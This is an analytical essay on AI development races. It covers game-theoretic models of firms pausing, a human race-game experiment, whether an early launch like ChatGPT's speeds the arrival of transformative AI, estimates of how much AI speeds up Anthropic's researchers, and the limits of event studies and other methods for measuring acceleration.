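Suppose the two firms are equally advanced and another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival paused. If that month carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk reaches 3%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will do the same.

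In this model, when one firm stops early, its rival continues alone for a while, but never past the point where the two would have stopped together, and it may stop well before. This is because advancing further is more profitable when a competitor is close behind, and a competitor that has stopped falls steadily further behind. One company's restraint can therefore slow progress at the frontier without any agreement between the firms.

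The result depends on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. If they learn too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, meaning that neither would gain by stopping alone. If they learn faster, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat too far. On average, the overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay in learning of a stop.

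The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a situation so dangerous that each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. The firms still race to disaster if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make the outcome worse, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

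### Slowing down as a gamble on the rival

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to slow down and speed up again, which is closer to what Amodei means by pacing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. The authors find three possibilities:

- If the danger is low, the firms race.
- If it is high, a firm would want to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so racing all the time isn't an equilibrium.
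- In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.

In one of the paper's examples of the middle case, the leader starts slightly ahead of its rival and exactly level with safety knowledge. It slows to the pace of safety knowledge and lets the rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again. Measured against its initial profits, the attempt is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 that racing from the start would have been worth.

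If the rival also slows down after catching up, the same attempt is worth about 0.370 according to the model's formulas, or 7% more than racing. The possible gain is almost five times the possible loss, so with these numbers the leader should try if it thinks the chance that its rival will follow is more than about 17%. The parameters are invented, and a bigger lead or a faster-growing market would change that threshold. But the example shows that slowing down can make sense even when a company isn't confident that others will follow, as long as it can see what they do and resume racing if they don't slow down.

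Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's systems only at deployment, some time after development. A firm that breaks its promise to slow down can then build a larger lead before anyone notices. In the middle case, if the hazard also stays below a certain ceiling, the firms can sustain pacing only when the delay between development and deployment is short enough. A company that holds back a finished model to avoid provoking its rivals, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, may therefore make mutual restraint harder if it keeps developing stronger models in private. Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models could help, provided rivals believe the evaluators.

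### People playing a race game

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar situation. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as competing technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

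In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away:

| Choices | Payment in that round |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 point each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |
| Both Unsafe | 2 points each |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

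Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

The rules made a single Unsafe move very tempting. In a nine-round race (the expected length), two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and expect about 99 points, even with the maximum risk at 90%. This may be why the maximum risk made so little difference.

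The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. One would expect this pattern if one player's restraint encourages the other's, though the researchers warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

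The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical result depends on which other variables the researchers include. When both players had chosen Safe on their last move, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

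A player who slowed down in the game protected only their own winnings, whereas all the economic models above assume a disaster that hits everyone. A real company that slows down could also reduce the danger to its competitors, which might make them more willing to slow down too, or more willing to let it make the sacrifice alone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game with up to five players. The models differed in how they responded to rivals and to being behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe.

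## Whether an early advance lasts, fades or grows

If fear of Claude made OpenAI launch ChatGPT three months early, transformative AI might arrive three months early, or only a few days early. Karnofsky thought the history of other technologies made it fairly clear that moving the first date by a month doesn't move the second by a month.

The commenter who had estimated three to five months replied that releasing a product N months early speeds up AI progress by at least N months. The commenter expected the gain to grow because an early product brings investment, chip orders and new researchers into the field sooner, and better AI then helps people build the next AI. Karnofsky didn't see how the acceleration could exceed N months.

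### Calendar time or visible capability

Whether an early advance lasts, fades or grows depends largely on what draws money and talent into AI. Karnofsky described two models of this, and the names used for them here are only labels.

In the calendar model, ChatGPT created as much excitement as investors could act on, and after that the only limit was the months they needed to raise funds, hire people and build data centres. An earlier launch starts this work earlier, so the advance lasts.

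In the capability model, investment depends on how good the best public AI is. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and could have earned just as much, if nobody had seen ChatGPT first, so it would have attracted the same investment anyway. Most of the gain from ChatGPT therefore disappears soon after GPT-4 comes out.

A fictional example shows how much the two models differ. Suppose a field makes 1 unit of progress a month until a popular product appears. After that, the monthly pace rises by 0.1 units every month as money and people arrive. Transformative AI needs 120 units. If the product comes out in month 0, the field reaches 120 units in month 40, when its pace is 5 units a month.

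Suppose instead that the product comes out in month 3, and that a much better AI model comes out that month either way. In the calendar model, investment stays three months behind, and transformative AI arrives in month 42.4. In the capability model, investors see the better AI model and immediately invest as much as they would have if the product had come out in month 0. The field loses only the extra 0.45 units it would have made in the first three months, which take about three days to make up at 5 units a month.

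| What investment follows | Arrival with the product in month 0 | Arrival with the product in month 3 | Gain from the early product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Month 40.0 | Month 42.4 | 2.4 months |
| Half of each | Month 40.0 | Month 41.2 | 1.2 months |
| Visible capability | Month 40.0 | Month 40.1 | 3 days |

("Half of each" means that the better model closes half of the gap in investment.)

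Even the calendar model gives less than three months, because the field was already making some progress before the product came out. In that model, the gain is N × (1 − p₀/p), where p₀ is the pace before the product and p is the pace when transformative AI arrives. Here that is 3 × (1 − 1/5), or 2.4 months. If progress speeds up more, the gain gets closer to three months but never exceeds that.

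Karnofsky guessed that the truth lies between the two models. He thought investment depends a lot on revenue, which depends partly on how capable AI is and partly on how long companies have had to sell it. Later events fit this guess. Google took about a year to answer ChatGPT with Gemini, which looks like the calendar model. Anthropic's revenue looks more like the capability model, since a lot of it came from programmers who started paying once coding agents worked well.

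He thought governments might follow the calendar model more closely than researchers do, because regulation responds slowly to public attention. If so, the early release of ChatGPT may have brought regulation forward by more than it did research.

### Whether compounding adds months

The commenter's strongest reason for calling N a lower bound was that AI speeds up AI research. Karnofsky answered that nearly all the releases and demonstrations that bring in money would have happened before transformative AI anyway. If they all happen three months earlier, it isn't clear why transformative AI should arrive more than three months earlier.

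The simplest case, in which progress depends only on how good AI already is, supports Karnofsky. A field that reaches one level of capability three months early will reach every later level three months early too, however steeply progress accelerates. The same three months does become a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. Being three months ahead means being 19% more capable when capability doubles every 12 months, and twice as capable when it doubles every three months.

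The lead in time shrinks if some of what research needs arrives on a fixed schedule. In Gan's arrival formula, for example, research capacity doubles every 12 months regardless of what AI can do. If transformative AI is 24 months away and the field is given the results of its first three months of research at the start, transformative AI arrives only about 0.8 months earlier. The gain is small because researchers have so many more chips near the end of the period that they would have done the same work in less than a month.

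The gain exceeds three months only if the early product causes something that would otherwise have happened much more than three months later. Suppose ChatGPT's launch persuaded a manufacturer to start building a chip factory in 2023 that it would otherwise have started in 2025. The factory would then be ready two years early, and a product that was three months early could bring transformative AI forward by more than three months. This could also happen if the timing of a launch determines whether a race starts at all. But the commenter didn't identify a decision like this, and without one, N is better treated as an upper limit than a lower one.

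### Overhang

An early advance can also use up potential that would have made later progress faster. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. For example, an overhang builds up when chips keep getting cheaper but nobody trains large models on them, or when nobody scales up a known method.

The forum participant who was glad that GPT-3 came early, when chips were weaker, argued that early scaling makes powerful AI arrive sooner but slows takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The participant thought this was a good trade because it gives people longer to study systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. They acknowledged that it looks like a bad trade to someone working on safety theory that doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI, because that person mainly needs more years before powerful AI arrives.

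By a rough calculation, the overhang from cheaper chips alone would make up about six months of a two-year delay. The price of computing has historically fallen by around 30% a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so after two years the same budget buys about twice as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year once a race starts, it doubles every six months, so starting with twice as much would save the late starters six months. To make up the other 18 months, they would have to spend far more than the pioneers did, or already know much better methods.

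There are several problems with using overhang to defend early scaling:

- Without the AI boom, chips would have improved less, so the overhang would have been smaller. The participant accepted that the boom had improved chips, but thought this didn't affect the trade between timelines and takeoff.
- Late starters can't use all of the slack at once. They still have to build data centres, and they have to learn from medium-sized models before they can train very large ones.
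- Early scaling uses up slack only if it doesn't also cause people to create more. GPT-3 and ChatGPT used existing chips, but they also persuaded companies to order many more.

The argument also fits 2020 much better than 2026. There was plenty of spare computing capacity for training GPT-3, but chips are now scarce. Anthropic's spending mostly leads to new capacity, so the company can't claim to be using up an overhang of idle chips.

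A single company can have a small overhang. Todd suggested in spring 2026 that Anthropic might have trained Claude Mythos Preview with an unusually large increase in compute, because Mythos cost customers about five times as much, which suggested a model about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute that quickly, so such a jump would bring capabilities forward and slower progress would follow. Todd thought this, or a fluke, was a more plausible explanation for Mythos's lead than AI speeding up research.

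### How much faster Anthropic's researchers work

The best reason to think that early gains might grow is that AI systems were doing much of the work of AI research by 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

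In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to estimate their uplift, the factor by which Mythos raised their output compared with using no AI. The median answer was a factor of four. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, criticised the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. When he wrote, Anthropic had published very little about the poll, and "four times as productive" could mean very different things:

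- AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration.
- AI helps as much as employing four times as many similar people. This is worth much less, because a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is worth less again, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

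Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial figure was about 1.55. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe it was 4, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years.

A survey by the AI evaluation group METR (2026) also suggests that a question's wording affects the answers. Participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR thinks people tend to answer in terms of speed even when asked about value.

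In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. He started with Anthropic's report that its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as they had before AI agents. He then assumed that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing, in this way:

Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

Y is research output, c is the amount of code, o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of the values that the people he asked considered reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

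Kwa argues that uplift would be 2.75 even if code is useless without ideas to test. Researchers would then have moved their time away from coding, so for code to have risen eightfold anyway, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The hours this saved would have gone into other research. If code is instead a good substitute for other work, researchers would have moved towards coding. A roughly fourfold hourly speedup would then be enough to explain the eightfold rise, and uplift would be about 3.

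Counting lines of code is a weaker part of the method. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In an experiment from early 2025, programmers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although this figure was very uncertain. If the same was true at Anthropic, the uplift would fall to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code that is fun to write but barely useful. On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code, which may make the estimate too low.

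Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The best guess for spring 2026 seems to be an uplift between Greenblatt's 1.55 and Kwa's 2.5.

### Why AI progress speeds up less than researchers do

A researcher who works four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. Greenblatt therefore estimates the speed of AI research, meaning the search for better algorithms, as:

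L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers work faster. Overall progress is then roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). The table applies the same steps to the other estimates.

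| Researcher uplift | Speed of AI research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 (the median in Anthropic's poll) | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

People sometimes compare figures from different columns of this table. Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 is higher because it is the uplift needed to double all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

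The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and over this range a fourfold uplift makes AI progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's conversion was far more conservative. In April 2026 it estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or an uplift of around 40 if it meant the poll's fourfold figure. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast.

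### Progress at Anthropic by October 2026

Later evidence suggests that uplift rose quickly after the spring. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

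METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Todd's explanation may still be right for Mythos, but it can't account for a whole year of faster progress.

If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, that speedup requires an uplift of about 4.2. But METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and the same calculation then gives an uplift of only about 2.

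Cotra (2026) reaches a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She reasons that if overall progress doubles and larger training runs aren't the cause, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so she squares that number and concludes that researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.

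Cotra adds that gains from AI tools fade because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement then takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. To sustain a doubled pace without buying chips any faster, a company needs uplift to keep rising. Cotra therefore puts current uplift at perhaps tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. If uplift stopped rising, Anthropic would keep the progress it had already made, but its pace would gradually fall back towards its old level.

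Greenblatt's low guess for April may have been right at the time, but he didn't expect what followed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

Whether uplift keeps rising depends on what AI still can't do. Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each person could direct far more work. It also lists possible obstacles, such as people reviewing code more slowly than Claude writes it, or a shortage of chips and electricity. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this, because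 Anthropic had METR remove its analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year.

This suggests that a month gained in 2026 will last better than a month gained in 2022, though it doesn't make N a lower bound. Progress now depends more on how good AI already is and less on the date. There may also be less time for the gain to fade. On Gan's assumptions, three extra months of research is worth about 1.7 months if the milestone is 12 months away, compared with 0.8 if it is 24 months away.

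### Gains kept inside the company and gains sold to rivals

Anthropic keeps some of its gains to itself. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling METR that this was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also uses new models internally before selling them. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking at just the public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, and that the acceleration becomes clear only after adding the internal models.

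If all of the gains stay inside Anthropic, how far it brings a milestone forward depends on how much faster it moves than its closest rival. Suppose that, at the old pace, Anthropic is 24 months of work from the milestone and OpenAI is 26. If AI help doubles Anthropic's speed, it finishes in month 12. If OpenAI had no AI help, it would finish in month 26, so Anthropic would have brought the milestone forward by 14 months. But if OpenAI works 1.8 times as fast, it finishes in month 14.4, and Anthropic brings the milestone forward by only 2.4 months.

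The smaller figure is probably much more accurate, because OpenAI has research agents of its own. METR's doubling can't all be attributed to Anthropic's existence, since OpenAI would be using AI to speed up its research even without Anthropic. Estimating Anthropic's effect requires the difference between the two companies' uplift, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI.

If Anthropic sells the same tools to its rivals, Claude's effect on their progress depends on how much better it is than the next-best tool they could use. Suppose a rival gets an uplift of 2.5 from Claude and would get 2.3 from its own agent. By Greenblatt's formula, Claude makes the rival's progress about 3.6% faster, a gain of 13 days over a year. If the rival's own agent gave an uplift of only 1.55, the gain would be about 2.6 months over a year. A rival can also gain from distillation, by training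 its own agent on Claude's answers.

Speeding up a rival brings the milestone forward only if the rival reaches it before Anthropic would have. Otherwise the sales mainly reduce Anthropic's lead, so several companies have the same capability sooner. Revenue from the sales also buys Anthropic more computing power, which could help it reach the milestone sooner.

If Anthropic closed, the work customers had done with Claude would also last better than the methods the company had kept private. Customers would lose Claude but keep the code they had written and any discoveries they had made with it. The private methods would reach other developers only if former employees brought them to new jobs or somebody else worked them out.

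## Methods of measuring acceleration and their limits

Most estimates of how much an AI company accelerates the field are one person's guess. OpenAI used a more systematic method before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, recruiting people with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect the rest of the industry.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

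OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* defines "acceleration risk" broadly, to include racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and shorter AI timelines. Forecasters predicted how concrete indicators of this risk would change if OpenAI altered the timing, publicity or commercial terms of the launch. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI added that, judging by its recent launches, quiet publicity may not help much when a product has new abilities that people can easily try. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description.

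OpenAI published neither the indicators nor the size of the predicted effects. The forecasters might have thought that a six-month delay would hold the field back by five months, or by five days. They might also have expected it to protect safety standards without changing timelines, since the definition includes both. OpenAI said that worries about acceleration were one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch, but it didn't wait another six months or explain why.

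A separate evaluation concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by raising demand there for competing products. This result is more useful because it identifies a channel that someone could later check. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

No developer seems to have published a similar exercise since. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, and the February 2026 report has sections on "acceleration dynamics" and on the benefits of operating as a frontier company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems pose high risks anyway, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of advancing the frontier, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage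 regulation. The policy doesn't require an estimate of how much Anthropic speeds those competitors up, which is one of the main drawbacks to weigh against the benefits.

Researchers have at least five methods to choose from, and each has a serious weakness here.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | Predictions with and without a decision | The predicted difference | Nobody can check the forecast for the path not taken |
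| Event studies | Release dates, plus prices or rivals' actions around them | The average change around a release | Releases overlap, and research takes months to respond |
| Constructed controls | The history of companies that Anthropic didn't affect | The gap between the real history and the constructed one | Anthropic has affected every close competitor |
| Structural models | Assumptions about payoffs, research and danger | Arrival dates with and without the developer | Nobody has measured the most important inputs |
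| Expert judgement | What well-informed people know and believe | A range of months | The best-informed people tend to have a stake |

### Forecasting both branches of a decision

Conditional forecasts can give a direct answer in months if the question has an outcome that people can check. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute addressed this in a pilot study of how very fast AI progress would affect society by defining a threefold acceleration in terms of growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms.

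In an example from Anthropic's policy, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase, and tripling it would give a 729-fold increase. A forecaster could estimate when the frontier will pass a given level of effective compute if Anthropic releases its next model, and when it will do so if Anthropic holds the model back.

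Only one of these two forecasts can be checked against what happened. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months, so nobody could measure how accurate the predictions about a delayed launch were.

Two conditional forecasts can also differ for reasons other than the decision. Suppose a company is likely to delay a model only if the model is disappointing. Forecasters might correctly predict that rivals will reach the next milestone four months later if the company delays. But perhaps three of those months come from the disappointing model, which gives rivals less to fear and copy, and only one comes from the delay. OpenAI wanted to know the effect of the delay alone, and forecasters can easily confuse the two effects.

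A company could make release delays independent of model quality by tossing a coin to decide whether to release some of its models now or a month later. Anthropic and OpenAI seem unlikely to do this with a flagship model, though they might accept it for a minor one.

A good general track record in forecasting also may not carry over to AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people with excellent forecasting records predicted AI's inputs, among other things. By the time of the summary, their forecasts for the price of computing and for the most expensive training run were both inaccurate, and the latest estimate of the price of computing was outside their 90% confidence interval. Specialists don't necessarily do better, since Cotra's older forecast of that price was also wrong, though by less. If good forecasters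 misjudge quantities that researchers track closely, we should expect larger errors about how OpenAI's managers would have reacted to a launch that never happened.

### Event studies

An event study compares an outcome just before and just after many similar events. If the events happen at random times, other influences should roughly average out.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used this method to see how the yields on American government bonds moved around 47 AI releases. Economic theory suggests that yields should rise if investors expect either enormous growth or a catastrophe, because both make it less worthwhile to save. The basic model is:

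Δy(t) = μ + Σᵢ Σₛ α(s) × D(i, s, t) + ε(t)

- Δy(t) is the change in yield on day t.
- μ is the average daily trend.
- α(s) is the typical extra change s days after a release, with s running from −15 to 15.
- D(i, s, t) is 1 if day t falls exactly s trading days after release i, and 0 otherwise.
- ε(t) is everything else that moved yields that day.

Adding up α(s) from day −15 onwards gives the total movement around a typical release.

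An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, most of them closed. Björkegren found the same for closed models, with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points around the median release. But yields rose by about as much around open-weight releases, and the effect was close to zero when he pooled the two kinds. He also found no meaningful difference between releases close to the frontier and releases far behind it. If bond yields tracked the speed of AI progress, they would probably respond more to better models.

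The method also has a problem with overlapping release windows. Each window lasts 31 trading days, and the 47 releases span less than three years, so an average trading day falls inside about two windows. Björkegren handles this by assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add up. He also has to assume that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields. These assumptions may be tolerable for bonds, but they are much worse for a study of acceleration, because companies choose their release dates partly in response to each other, and that response is what the study is supposed to measure.

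Shorter windows after each release would overlap less, but they would miss most of how competitors respond. Google took about a year to respond to ChatGPT with Gemini, and a window that long would also include the releases of GPT-4, the first Claude and Llama 2.

Even the date of an event can be unclear. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at share prices around 29 releases by frontier developers, and finds that the shares most sensitive to AI did better around those releases than the least sensitive ones. It lists DeepSeek's R1 twice, on 20 January 2025, when the model came out, and on 27 January, when the American stock market reacted. If investors needed a week to notice a model that anyone could download, it will be even harder to date when OpenAI's staff heard rumours about an unreleased Claude.

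Information about a model can also get out before its release. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on the release week of GPT-5 had begun to move by early August 2025, a few days before the release, so he starts his windows three weeks ahead. If rivals learn of a model months in advance and adjust their plans then, comparing the weeks before and after its release will show no response.

### What share prices can't reveal

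Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes rumours from the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Amodei said in an essay that no security incident had caused the delay. He also used the essay to propose legislation and announce that more than 100 employees were moving from building models to safety and security work.

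Investors could have been pleased about the delay, relieved about the rumours, or hopeful that new laws would burden competitors more than Anthropic. Nobody can separate these explanations using one morning's trading. Even if the 7% could be attributed to a single cause, it would measure a change in Anthropic's value, and there is no obvious way to convert that into months of AI progress.

The share prices of Anthropic's competitors would be more informative, since they should fall if investors think Anthropic is pulling ahead and rise if investors expect the competitors to learn a lot from it. However, OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Alphabet does, but it is Anthropic's shareholder and supplier as well as its competitor, so it could gain or lose from good news about Claude.

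Prediction markets on release dates avoid some of this because they measure time rather than money. If the expected date of OpenAI's next model became ten days earlier in the hour after a Claude release, that would be decent evidence that the release affected the product's timing. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive seem more relevant but are easy to misread. Suppose the median forecast moves from 2033 to 2032 because of a new Claude. The model may have made general AI arrive sooner, or forecasters may only have learned from it that progress was already faster than they thought.

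### The missing comparison group

Economists often estimate the effect of a one-off event by constructing a comparison from places that didn't experience it. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller did this for a tobacco control programme that California began in 1989. They constructed a weighted average of several other American states that closely matched California's cigarette sales before the programme, then compared California with that average afterwards. By 2000, California's annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower than the average.

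Doing the same for Anthropic would require a mixture of AI developers that Anthropic hasn't affected. But it has affected all its main competitors, as well as any Chinese developers that train on Claude's answers.

Using affected companies as the comparison hides part of the effect. If Anthropic speeds up OpenAI by 10% and the comparison companies by 6%, a researcher would see OpenAI pull ahead by only about 4% and would miss the 6% speed-up they share. If Anthropic affected every company equally, the estimate would be zero however large the effect was. The shared speed-up matters most when estimating whether the whole field moves faster.

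A researcher could instead compare AI with other fields, such as batteries or gene sequencing, but those fields don't depend on AI chips. If AI progress accelerated when chips became cheaper, the estimate of Anthropic's effect would include the effect of the chips. The large cloud companies' spending causes the same problem, because it affected every AI developer at once.

*Certificates without Electrons* (2026) shows what a workable comparison requires. It estimates how training and running AI models affect electricity demand by comparing more and less exposed groups at several intervals before and after each release. Only the companies know when training starts, so the study counts backwards from the release date. The earliest intervals also serve as a check, since the groups shouldn't be drifting apart before training could have begun. This can work for electricity because each data centre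 draws power in a particular place. Knowledge of a good technique spreads, so frontier developers can't be divided into more and less exposed groups.

### Models and judgement

A structural model such as Gan's contest model needs no comparison group because it calculates how AI would have progressed without the developer, but nobody has measured the inputs to that calculation.

Even when all of a model's inputs are fixed, the share of an outcome attributed to one cause can depend on the order in which causes are removed. In Gan's model, companies race both because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65% of the gap. Anyone estimating competition's share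 of the risk therefore has to specify what happens to the other cause.

Expert judgement can include facts that no dataset records, such as why a company brought a launch forward. It works better when people estimate each step separately. Christiano and his critic, for example, found that they agreed about how much extra investment ChatGPT led to but not about how much each dollar sped up AI progress.

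The main problem is finding impartial judges, because the people who know the most about Anthropic tend to own shares in it. Amodei's admission that leading the field accelerates it is credible because it goes against his interest, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Independent critics see much less of the evidence, and many have argued publicly for years that Anthropic does harm, which makes it awkward for them to conclude that the effect is small.

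People at a rival developer are probably the best witnesses to how it responded. OpenAI's managers, for example, know whether Claude changed their plans in November 2022. An OpenAI release schedule from October 2022 would be better evidence than anyone's opinion, including theirs, because people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

### Too few releases

Suppose somebody solves all of these problems and knows when rivals would have released 12 models without Anthropic. The real releases differ from those dates partly because of Anthropic and partly because training runs fail, chips arrive late and managers change their minds. If these unrelated causes move each release by about two months (the standard deviation), the standard error of the average shift is:

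2 / √12 ≈ 0.58 months

Chance alone would move the average by more than 1.96 standard errors, about 1.1 months, only one time in 20. By the usual statistical standard, a smaller shift can't be distinguished from chance. The researcher would miss a true effect of exactly 1.1 months about half the time, and would have an 80% chance of detecting one of about 1.6 months.

Smaller effects need many more releases:

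| Average shift | Releases needed to tell it from chance |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 |
| 1.1 months | 12 |
| 18 days | 44 |
| 1 week | 290 |

Several plausible estimates of Anthropic's effect are a few weeks, and a study of 12 releases would probably miss an effect of that size. Such an effect could still matter. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore be almost worthless as a defence of Anthropic, because it would be likely whether the critics were right or wrong.

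The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats the 12 releases as independent, when events such as a chip shortage delay every developer. If the unrelated shifts have a correlation of just 0.2 with each other, the 12 releases carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the smallest detectable shift rises from 1.1 months to 2.

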